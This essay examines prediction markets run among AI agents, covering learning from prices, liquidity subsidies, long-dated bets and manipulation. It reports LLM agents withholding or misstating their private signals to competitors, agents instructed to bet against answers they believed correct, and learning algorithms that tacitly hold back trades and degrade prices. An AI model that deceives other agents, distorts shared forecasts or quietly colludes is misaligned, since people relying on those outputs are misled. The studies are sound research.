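| Easy | At least two are yes | One signal | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 | Almost 1 |
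| Medium | All three are yes | One signal | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 1 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are yes | One signal | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two are yes | Two signals | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Hard level is the rocket example. The Very Hard level has three signals, A, B and C. The first agent sees B and C, the second sees A and C, and the third sees A and B. Each agent sees two yeses, but the answer depends on the signal it can't see, so each starts at 0.50.

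The first agent sets the price at 0.50. It would have chosen 0 if B and C had both been no, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is yes. The second agent leaves the price at 0.50, and the third agent can infer C from the lack of a trade. If C were no, the second agent would have seen that, inferred that B was yes, and, knowing that A was also yes, raised the price to 1. It didn't, so C must be yes, and the contract is worth 0.

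This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat but their own. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but apparently none recognised it in the market.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open models, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. Eight teams each had three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. All four contracts are separable, so perfect reasoners should have found the answer at every level.

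The Easy result is good evidence that agents can learn from prices, because an agent relying on its own signal would have stopped at 0.75. At the Medium level, the last agent sees a "no" and knows the answer without looking at the price, so that result isn't good evidence of learning. The median of 0.73 at the Hard level is well above 0.25, but it may overstate how much the agents inferred, because the weaker models' prices also ended near 0.75 at the Very Hard level, where the right price was 0. Galanis attributes this to noisy trading, but a general lean towards "yes" would also explain it. The experiment can't rule out such a lean, because every market at a given level used the same three signals.

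The medians also don't show how badly many markets did. Across all 1,772 markets, the median Brier score was 0.007, but the average was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.50. At the Very Hard level, 30.3% of markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer.

### Messages, rounds, instructions and feedback

Agents could post public messages in half of the experimental conditions. One honest message from each agent would have been enough to answer any of the questions, but allowing messages had no detectable effect on accuracy. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 0.8 in the average log loss, which was 5.2 overall.

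The agents were competing for money, so they had a reason to be secretive. Their private notes averaged about 84 words and their public messages 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each message revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or misstated it. Agents withheld or misstated their signals more at the three harder levels than at the Easy level, so honest messages were less common where they would have been most useful.

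Extra rounds didn't help either, and neither did telling agents to maximise their profit over the whole market instead of the current round. The agents showed little sign of planning ahead. They revealed more of their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. The first and second agents could have revealed their signals in their own last trades without reducing their profit, but they revealed no more then.

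In 1,728 further markets, each agent first read a summary of what had and hadn't affected the earlier results. Accuracy didn't improve, and agents became more secretive. But the summary included only general findings, such as that messages had no effect, and left out the agent's own past trades and their outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents could learn from their own records.

Profits were a poor guide to which agents had supplied information. The third agent earned about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second lost £100. Even with perfect reasoning, the third agent would earn the most, because it trades after the others have revealed their signals. If agents keep their winnings, influence will therefore shift to those that trade last unless the engineer varies the trading order.

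### What more capable models changed

In the January markets, teams with higher scores on a general index of AI ability made fewer disastrous errors, but their median market was no more accurate. Galanis then ran 576 markets in April 2026 with three leading models of the time, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the table, a final price counts as right if it was within 0.1 of the contract's true value, wrong if within 0.1 of the opposite value, and hedged if within 0.1 of 0.50.

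| Share of markets | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: right | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium: right | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Very Hard: right | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Very Hard: wrong | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Very Hard: hedged | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |

At the Hard level, the April teams were right in 51.4% of markets, compared with 43.8% for the four most capable January teams. These results measure learning from prices better than the perfect score at the Medium level does.

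At the Very Hard level, the newer models mostly hedged where many of the earlier ones had been confidently wrong, although the most capable January teams had already made much of that change. A hedged price near 0.50 is much safer for anyone who relies on it, since its Brier score is about 0.25 instead of nearly 1. But each agent would also have forecast 0.50 without a market.

Galanis compares this failure with the two steps of reasoning that most people manage. The comparison is only suggestive, because no people traded in these markets. The experiment also didn't test models released later in 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the limit may have changed.

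### When to share the evidence outright

An engineer who controls all the agents can have them tell one another what they know, for example through debate, but agents in an open discussion often fail to mention the facts that matter. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested groups of agents on 65 tasks in which each agent held some facts that the others lacked. In one task, they had to choose where to evacuate people. One agent knew that the river was just below a bridge, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. The agents needed both facts to rule out the bridge.

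Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use the facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in the first round on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Just asking agents to share everything was less effective. It brought GPT-4.1 groups to 46.7% on three tasks, compared with 73.3% for a single agent with all the facts. Longer discussions didn't close the gap. *Consilience* (2026) describes a similar problem in human groups, which spend more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows.

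Li and colleagues designed the tasks to make the shared facts favour a wrong answer, so groups would probably do better on ordinary questions. The benefit of full disclosure is still clear, because the comparison used the same tasks with and without it.

If the documents are too long to share in full, a short routine can recover much of the benefit of sharing them. In a study by Li and colleagues, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading answer might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks ranged from 72.7% to 80.0% across the three models they tried.

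Nobody has run a market on these tasks, but it would probably struggle because early trades would push the price towards the wrong answer that the shared facts favour. Galanis's agents knew which signals the others had seen, but agents reading different documents usually don't know what kinds of facts the others might have, so they would find it much harder to interpret a price change.

When the relevant facts fit in a few pages, an engineer should therefore have the agents list them, or give all the documents to one agent, before any agent makes a final forecast. The agents can still bet afterwards if they disagree about what the facts mean, although sharing the facts will probably make their errors more alike.

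Markets are more useful when agents can't share their evidence, for example because the documents belong to different companies or a tool produces a score that nobody can explain. A single contract may be enough if each agent's evidence points in the same direction whatever the others know, as in a count of passed tests. If the meaning of one fact depends on another, as with the two coins, the market also needs contracts on the separate facts.

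## What a price means when few traders take part

Agents can't learn from one another's trades if nobody trades, and careful reasoners may decline to trade because an offer to bet is evidence that accepting it is a mistake.

### Why a careful trader declines

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an example in which two traders consider an even one-dollar bet. Trader 1 would bet that an event happens and Trader 2 that it doesn't. The evidence takes one of five forms, and neither trader can always tell which. The table gives the probability of each combination of evidence and outcome.

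| Evidence | Event happens | It doesn't | Trader 1 can tell it is | Trader 2 can tell it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the evidence is 3. Trader 1 knows it is 3 or 4 and gives the event a two-thirds chance. Trader 2 knows it is 2 or 3 and gives the event a one-third chance. Both expect to win a bet against each other, so both accept it if neither asks why the other is willing.

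Now suppose each trader does ask what the other's acceptance reveals. Trader 2 would refuse after evidence 1, which makes the event 80% likely. So if Trader 1 knows only that the evidence is 1 or 2, and Trader 2 accepts, the evidence must be 2 and Trader 1 should refuse. Trader 1 would also refuse after evidence 5, and therefore bets only after 3 or 4. Trader 2 can work this out, and should refuse after 4 or 5, because Trader 1's acceptance would then mean the evidence is 4. Both accept only when the evidence is 3, which gives the event an even chance. Neither then expects to gain, so any fee or dislike of risk stops the bet.

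Milgrom and Stokey prove that the same thing happens whenever certain conditions hold. The traders must have no other reason to trade, such as insurance, and must agree on what each piece of evidence would mean. It must also be common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The traders may start with different opinions about the event, provided they have already made all the bets those opinions justify.

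Under these conditions nobody can profit from private information, so nobody has a reason to pay for it. Trade can continue if traders reason less deeply. In the example, if Trader 1 checks only whether Trader 2 would accept after evidence 3 and after evidence 4, Trader 1 finds that Trader 2 would accept in both cases, learns nothing, and takes the bet. AI agents that think only a step or two ahead might still bet with one another, but an engineer who counted on those bets would be relying on the agents' mistakes.

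### Who pays for the first trade

A logical inductor avoids the problem by definition, since the reasoner has to trade any amount at its posted prices. The LMSR also avoids it, because a program accepts every bet and the operator covers the program's limited loss.

Prediction markets moved from automated market makers to order books once they had enough volume, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). On an order book, the spread compensates market makers for bearing risk, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026). One risk is trading with someone who knows more, which market makers can afford only if they make enough money from noise traders. An obscure question attracts few noise traders, so market makers widen the spread or stay away. A market among a handful of AI agents probably needs a subsidy.

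### How the settings enter the price

With a subsidised program and small budgets, the price depends on b and on the agents' money as well as on their beliefs. Suppose ten agents each hold 10 units of money and believe that an event has a 90% chance. The LMSR opens at 0.50, and each agent in turn buys until the price reaches 0.90 or its money runs out. After the agents have spent a total of m, the price is

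p = 1 − 0.5 · e^(−m/b)

| b | Money spent | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.1 | 0.90 |
| 62 | 99.8 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.55 |

With b = 10, the first agent spends its whole budget, the second spends 6.1, and the other eight have no reason to trade. With b = 1,000, all ten spend their whole budgets and barely move the price. The price would end at the same point whether they believed 0.60 or 0.99, so a reader can't infer their belief from it.

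The price also depends on the betting rule. If each agent stakes a share of its money equal to the gap between its belief and the price, as in the experiment by Begin and colleagues, the price after one round with b = 100 is 0.64 instead of 0.82.

Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, proved that under the LMSR, traders with the same belief move the price exactly as far as one trader with their combined budget. The number of agents has no effect of its own, so a price of 0.82 could come from ten agents with 10 units each or from one agent with 100. An operator can therefore choose the liquidity parameter b by looking at total budgets, though Devanur and colleagues still call the choice "more (black) art than science".

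When a question has more than two possible answers, a trader with too little money can even push a price away from their own belief. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) shows that, under reasonable conditions, no market scoring rule for such questions always moves prices directly towards a trader's beliefs. For example, suppose three outcomes open at 0.333 each, b is 100, and an agent with 10 units believes the probabilities are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. Its best trade is to spend everything on the first outcome, which raises that price to 0.40 and lowers the other two to 0.30, although the agent thinks the second price was already too low. This can't happen with two outcomes, which is a reason to split a question into separate yes-or-no markets when budgets are small.

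### The cost of a large b and the cost of a small one

*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) separates the error of a price into three parts. The first comes from the traders' imperfect beliefs. The second is the market maker's effect on the price, which remains even after trading has settled. The third is how far the price still had to move if trading stopped before settling.

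They model traders with exponential utility, whose bets depend on their tolerance for risk and not on their wealth. From their equations, the price of a yes-or-no contract that opens at 0.50 settles where

log odds of the price = Σ tᵢ · (log odds of trader i's belief) / (b + Σ tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is trader i's risk tolerance, which works like a budget. The program affects the price as an extra trader would if that trader had tolerance b and believed the opening price was correct. If ten traders each have a tolerance of 10 and believe the probability is 0.90, the price settles at 0.88 with b = 10, 0.75 with b = 100 and 0.55 with b = 1,000.

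A small b reduces this pull, but traders who disagree then need more trades to reach the settled price. They can bet against one another only through the program, and when b is small, the price moves after only a few contracts change hands. For ten traders with a tolerance of 10 and b = 1, the formulas imply that halving the remaining price error takes about 69 trades, or seven rounds. In simulations, Dudík and colleagues found that a larger b gave lower total error when there were few trades, and a smaller b did better as the number of trades grew. To keep the pull constant, they recommend setting b in proportion to the total cash that traders are willing to spend.

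In the analysis, the traders' beliefs are fixed and their errors are independent, so adding traders brings the price closer to the truth. Copies of one AI model share errors, and no choice of b removes them.

When a market stops early, its final price also depends on the order of trading. Suppose two agents with 10 units each put the probability at 0.90 and 0.30, and each trades once. With b = 10, the price ends at 0.30 if the optimist goes first and at 0.74 if the pessimist does. With b = 100, it ends at 0.495 or 0.505, so the order hardly matters, but the agents also have little effect on the price.

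### What busy and quiet markets show

Most evidence from real exchanges concerns busy markets. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) studied Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to March 2026. It selected the 1,000 with the highest volume and could score 679 of them. Its measure of attention combined dollars traded, number of transactions and number of active accounts. A price counted as informative if, seven days before settlement, it was within 25 cents of the contract's final value.

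Prices were informative for 152 of the 171 contracts (89%) in the quarter with the most attention, and for 363 of the other 508 (71%). But this measure doesn't distinguish bad forecasts from uncertain events. A correct forecast of 70% always counts as uninformative because it misses the final value by at least 30 cents, while a 2-cent contract on a candidate with almost no chance nearly always counts as informative. The 2024 presidential election accounted for 79% of the trading volume in contracts with high attention and uninformative prices.

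Even the less popular contracts in this study were among the busiest 0.2% on Polymarket. Mancino and colleagues' main result is that 68.2% of the volume they scored was in contracts with informative prices, and they describe this as a figure for deep markets, not for the whole platform.

Kalshi's 2024 contracts on 24 House districts were much closer to the kind of market an engineer would build. They drew less than $10,000 each on average, and Kalshi was more accurate than FiveThirtyEight's polling model in only four districts. Crane and Strumpf calculate that a trader who believed the model would have earned 58 cents for each dollar staked, though the sample is small. At that rate, someone who managed to stake $500 on a district would have made only $290, which wouldn't pay for much research.

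An older study, *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008), found that contracts with greater liquidity, the ease of trading large amounts cheaply, were no better calibrated than others. This held whether liquidity was measured by narrow spreads, many open offers or high volume. The study used prices collected about every 30 minutes from the exchange TradeSports between 2003 and 2006, for sports and financial contracts that settled within a day.

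Tetlock also tested whether liquidity made prices more decisive, meaning closer to 0 or 100. Liquidity might fall because traders expect news, so he used activity in unrelated markets on the same exchange to isolate the effect of liquidity. In four of six tests, greater liquidity made prices significantly less decisive. Typically, a financial contract priced at 75 with a two-point spread would have been priced at 83 with a four-point spread. He attributes this to people who leave offers open without considering that better-informed traders will accept them. Those offers lost money during informative periods, and they absorbed trades that would otherwise have moved the price.

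Tetlock excluded contracts with fewer than ten units traded or on offer, or with a spread above 10% of the payout. His study therefore compares very busy markets with moderately busy ones, and can't show that a nearly empty market works well.

More recent data show that prices in thin markets can be slow to reflect news. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, matched Kalshi prices to the events of 1,438 professional basketball games, minute by minute. They estimated each team's chance of winning from the state of the game and the price before it started. When this estimate rose by 10 percentage points in a minute, the price rose by only about 6.4 points, and part of the rest followed over the next several minutes. In busy markets, prices reflected conspicuous events, such as a change of lead, more fully than other news, but in thin markets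 the same events left larger gaps. Traders couldn't easily profit from the delay because the spread was larger than the later price movement.

The two studies are compatible, because liquidity includes both low trading costs and a large number of open offers, or depth. A wide spread stops a trader from correcting a price. Greater depth makes each trade cheaper, but the trader needs more money to complete the correction. The LMSR has no spread, so raising b adds only depth. This increases both the reward for an informed agent and the budget the agent needs. If the budget stays the same, the price will reflect less of what the agent knows.

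### When a bet ties up money for years

A distant settlement date can keep traders away even from a popular question. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying $1. A buyer expects a 20% return whenever it settles. That is excellent if it settles in a day, but if it takes five years, a safe bond at 4% a year earns more, nearly 22%.

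The effect pushes prices towards 0.50, because betting against a long shot ties up more money than betting on it. Suppose an event in two years has a 5% chance and a safe investment would earn 8% by then. A trader who bets against the event at a price of p pays 1 − p for a contract worth 0.95 on average. This beats the safe investment only if p is above 0.12, while buying "yes" beats it only if p is below 0.046. Between those prices, a trader who knows the true probability and cares only about expected profit doesn't trade. Le's Kalshi figures fit this account. In five of six subjects, prices more than a month before closing were too close to 0.50, though long contracts may also differ in other ways.

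To isolate the effect, Maresca ran 400 markets, each with ten agents based on GPT-5.2. Every agent had $10,000 of play money and saw 200 random draws based on the event's true probability, which was 5% or 95%. The agents traded through an order book for ten rounds, then put their remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one. The event settled after four days or two years. In half the markets, agents also earned interest on the current value of their contracts.

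| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final spread (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Total trading per market | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points of error, and interest removed about 83% of that. An economic model that Maresca adapted to the experiment had predicted about 6 points. Maresca concludes that earlier work may overstate the problem, partly because real traders usually have less information about distant events. The larger effect was on participation, which affects how easily someone can distort a price.

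However, these agents were given good evidence, so each already had a good estimate and the price could stay fairly accurate with little money in the market. The experiment doesn't test whether anyone would do expensive research on a question that settles in two years. A small expected return would probably reduce accuracy most in such cases.

The results also show that AI agents respond to the opportunity cost of money that exists only in a prompt. An operator can remove that cost by giving agents a separate budget for each question that they can't use for anything else. If one budget covers many questions, the cost returns, because money tied up in a two-year contract can't earn anything on this week's questions.

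### Paying AI agents to find things out

An operator can create betting money at no cost, but every search, document and line of reasoning uses computation that someone has to buy. Under the LMSR, an agent that moves the price from p₀ to the correct probability p has an expected profit of

b · [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Suppose the operator lets agents exchange each unit of profit for a dollar of computation. The price of an event is 0.50, and a $5 investigation will show that its chance is either 60% or 40%. The expected profit is 0.0201b either way, so the research is worth doing only if b is at least about 248. At that value of b, the agent also needs a budget of about 55 to complete the trade. If b is 100, a rational agent won't investigate, and the price will stay at 0.50, which a reader could mistake for a forecast.

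If the operator pays for all the computation regardless of results, the subsidy no longer motivates research and only determines whose answer counts. This may be simpler for a small group, and it avoids a race in which several agents pay for the same research and the first to trade collects nearly all the profit. In the earlier example with b = 10, the first agent expects to make 3.4 units, the second 0.3 and the other eight nothing, although all ten know the same thing. In Galanis's experiment, where agents held different pieces of information, the last trader gained the most. Either way, an operator who lets agents keep their winnings should randomise the trading order for every question.

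Starting budgets should depend on b and on whether the agents learn from prices. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90 takes 1.6b, and moving it to 0.99 takes 3.9b. Galanis gave each agent ten times b, enough for any one of them to push the price almost to 1. This suits agents that treat the current price as evidence, because the last one to trade can set the price using what the whole group knows. For agents that ignore the price, smaller budgets are better, because the price then has to combine several opinions. But smaller budgets also keep the price near its starting point and can stop a single well-informed agent from correcting the others.

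Since a large b gives so much weight to the opening price, the operator should choose that price carefully. The operator can ask every agent for a probability first and open the market at the average. A market with no trades then returns the average instead of an arbitrary 0.50, and the subsidy pays only for improvements on it. The operator can also use the stated probabilities to simulate trading under many different orders and several values of b, which takes little compute. If the final price varies widely across the simulations, it depends heavily on the trading order and b.

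## Whether a determined trader can distort the price

Some traders care more about influencing the price than about winning the bet. A candidate might want a high price on their own victory to make their campaign look strong, and an oil company might want a low price on a climate contract to weaken the case for a new law. In a market of AI agents, the manipulator could be an agent whose instructions someone has altered, or one that would benefit from a decision based on the price.

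### How a manipulator's losses pay for the correction

Economists who expect manipulation to fail start from its cost. Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 stands at 0.60, which is the right probability. To raise the price to 0.90, a manipulator must buy 179 "yes" contracts for 138.6. Those contracts pay 107.5 on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is 31.1. A trader who knows the right probability can then return the price to 0.60 by buying 179 "no" contracts for 40.5. These pay 71.7 on average, so the trader's expected gain equals the manipulator's expected loss.

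| Price pushed from 0.60 to | Cost to the manipulator | Cost of pushing it back | Corrector's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 28.8 | 15.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 69.3 | 28.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.90 | 138.6 | 40.5 | 31.1 |

The reward for correcting a distorted price grows much faster than the distortion. Undoing a 30-point distortion earns nearly 60 times as much as undoing a five-point one, so small distortions are more likely to survive.

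In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. In their model, the other traders don't know the manipulator's target price. If they know only the average target, they allow for it, so that average has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target makes the manipulator more like a noise trader, whose losses make it worthwhile for others to become informed. In the earlier example, nobody made the $5 investigation because a market with b = 100 offered an expected profit of only about $2. If a manipulator pushed the price from 0.60 to 0.90, the expected profit would rise to about $31.

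*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post by Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, separates the effect of a manipulator's trade from the effect of expecting manipulators. If everyone else behaves the same, a manipulator's purchase raises the price. But the prospect of manipulators leads other traders to do more research and trade more, which improves accuracy on average. Hanson concedes that the theory depends on assumptions and that the experiments don't cover every case.

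One assumption is that the traders who correct a distorted price have enough money and are willing to risk it. In Dudík and colleagues' model of cautious traders, ten traders who all know that the right price is 0.60, each with a risk tolerance of 10, would bring the price down from 0.90 only to 0.79. With ten times the tolerance, they would bring it down to 0.64. They stop trading when the remaining profit no longer justifies the risk.

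Correctors must also know that the push contained no information. If they think the buyer is equally likely to be a manipulator, in which case the contract is worth 0.60, or an insider who knows it is worth 0.90, they will value it at 0.75, which is wrong in either case. A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider could prove they weren't a manipulator. Continuing to buy wouldn't prove it, because a manipulator with enough money could do the same.

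### Manipulators in the laboratory

Early laboratory tests suggested that manipulators do little lasting harm. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes two of these tests. In the first, some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders allowed for this, and the bonus had no lasting effect on accuracy. In the second, manipulators earned a bonus when outside observers guessed a particular value from the prices. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no worse.

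The manipulators in both experiments bore their own trading losses. Because all of them would benefit from a distorted price, each had a reason to let the others take the losses.

Deck and colleagues removed these restraints. Eight ordinary traders each had 300 units and a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. One manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money, and knew the true outcome. The manipulator earned nothing from trading and was rewarded only for the amount that outside forecasters put on the wrong outcome.

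In two sets of markets without manipulators, the correlations between the average price and the price implied by all the clues were 0.69 and 0.59. In the set with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so prices contained essentially none of the traders' information.

It isn't clear that the manipulators' trades caused this. Four of the 20 markets in the third set had no active manipulator, though the traders didn't know which four. Average prices in those four still stayed between 56 and 63, although the clues implied values ranging from 6 to 99. The possibility of manipulation may have stopped the traders from learning from one another. Each set of markets also used only one group of eight traders, so this group may have been worse at learning from one another.

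There is other evidence that suspicion does harm. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2019), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that manipulators made prices less informative. Decision-makers could still have benefited from following the prices, but often ignored them. The published version (2022) adds that suspicion led to worse decisions even when nobody manipulated the market.

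Deck and colleagues found that the manipulators mainly distorted completed trades, while the offers still open on the order book remained informative. Anyone who suspects manipulation on an exchange can therefore look at those offers as well as the price. The LMSR has no order book, so an AI market that uses it has no open offers to check.

Manipulators don't always lose money. In *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Veiga and Vorsatz (2008) tested a robot that bought shares early and sold them later, whatever the price. According to Deck and colleagues' summary of the paper's later version, the robot raised average prices only when the asset's value was low and some traders knew it exactly. It had no significant effect on the final price, but it made a profit at the human traders' expense.

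### Two field experiments with different results

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested manipulation at racetracks, where a horse's odds depend on its share of the money bet on the race. Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000, then cancelled them before the race. The bets visibly changed the odds and drew slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero and could have been due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi report that Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and that their effect seemed to disappear within about 20.

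Camerer's explanation changed between versions. The working paper, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?* (Camerer 1996), concluded that other bettors hadn't mistaken the bets for information. The published article suggests that some had and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. The second explanation is less reassuring, because the reactions might not cancel out in another market.

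Rasooly and Rozzi made bets and left them in place. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group and down by five in another, and left the third alone. Each market had at least ten traders, and the average was 27.

The gap between the first two groups was 10 points immediately after the bets. It fell to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days (95% interval about 3 to 8). So more than half of the distortion remained after two months, although that estimate is uncertain. In markets that were still open after 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points.

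Markets with more activity or an outside source of forecasts recovered faster. The table shows how much of the price distortion had disappeared after a week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
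| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Only the first difference is significant at the usual 5% level, and the researchers didn't assign these features at random. Metaculus may help because it gives traders a forecast that the manipulator hasn't affected. An operator of an AI market could get a similar benefit by showing the agents' pre-trading forecasts beside the price.

The profit from correcting these markets was tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move by five points, and 200 units were then worth $2 as a charitable donation. At a price of 0.50, undoing a push that cost the full 200 units would have earned about 9.5 units on average, or roughly ten cents. Automated traders on Manifold look for such errors, but most of the distortion remained.

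Risk aversion may also explain why the effect lasted. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation of 11 risk-averse traders with widely different opinions, trading removed only about 40% of a five-point push. With more traders, it removed more. But when traders fully adopted the market price as their own belief, trading removed none of the push. Agents that treat every price as evidence will therefore also learn from a manipulator's trades.

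In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi traded on 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank over the following days, but on every day they recorded, prices were still higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the distortion disappeared, compared with 51% in the play-money markets. This small sample shows no sign that real money made the markets harder to manipulate.

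The two field experiments differ in several ways, but I expect cancellation to matter most. When a racetrack bet is withdrawn, the odds return to normal unless other bettors have followed it. On Manifold, the distortion stays until someone spends money to remove it. Camerer therefore tested whether people follow a misleading bet, while Rasooly and Rozzi also tested whether they correct one. Races also finish within minutes, and regular bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be. An AI market is closer to Manifold in how it handles cancellation, since an agent's bet remains after its turn.

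### Hostile AI agents in a market and in a debate

Begin and colleagues added hostile agents to their market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They told each hostile agent to work out the right answer and bet against it. In a parallel set of debates, hostile agents argued for the answer they thought was wrong.

| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
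| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, and worse when most were hostile. But a single honest agent working alone scored 70.2%, higher than the market scored with any of these mixtures. The market is therefore useful only when nobody knows which agents to trust, because an engineer who knew that a particular agent was honest would do better to use that agent's answer.

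The market probably held up better because its hostile agents ran out of money. A hostile agent that starts with $100 and bets $45 on the wrong answer at a price of 0.50 has $55 left. If it identifies the right answer 70% of the time and keeps betting 45% of its money against that answer, it will typically have less than 5% of its money after ten questions. In a debate, an agent that has argued for ten wrong answers can speak just as much on the eleventh question.

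Begin and colleagues also tested a rule under which their program cancelled a hostile agent's bet when the price of the right answer was above 0.65. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight hostile agents and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. They describe this as hostile agents deterring themselves because an established price is expensive to overturn, but the agents didn't choose to skip those bets.

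The program also used the answer key to decide which bets to cancel. If the price of the right answer rose above 0.65, even through a hostile agent's mistake, the hostile agents stopped betting against it. No similar rule applied to wrong answers. This may explain how markets made up almost entirely of hostile agents beat a single honest agent, and it makes the gain weak evidence of how real manipulators would behave. Begin and colleagues call the result an upper bound because their overconfident agents bet heavily even at high prices.

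Galanis tested a milder distortion by opening markets at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, whatever the agents' signals implied. The opening price had no detectable effect on average accuracy. Conditions favoured correction because each agent had £1,000 and moving the price from 0.70 to 0.30 cost only about £85. On the hardest puzzle, though, markets that opened closer to the truth produced more of the extreme errors. The typical market was unaffected, so this looks more like unstable reasoning than successful manipulation.

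### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Traders can also distort a price together without anyone planning it. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated informed traders that used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more. The programs learned to earn more than they would under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent to cooperate. Prices became less efficient as a result.

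An informed trader who buys heavily reveals what they know and loses the chance to profit from it again. Several informed traders can therefore earn more if they all trade gently, but each is tempted to buy more before the others do. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues identify price-trigger strategies as one way that algorithms keep trading gently. Under this strategy, a trader holds back until the price moves suspiciously far, then trades aggressively for a while, which punishes whoever traded too heavily.

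Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which these programs didn't have. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", and it matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but less to someone who wants an accurate price.

The result may not carry over to a small LMSR market. Galanis points out that the traders' combined profit in such a market depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome. If all the agents know that the right probability is 0.90 and the market opens at 0.50, they can expect to earn 36.8 together by moving the price to 0.90, and less if they stop earlier. Holding back helps informed traders when noise traders keep arriving with more money to lose, but an AI market may have no noise traders.

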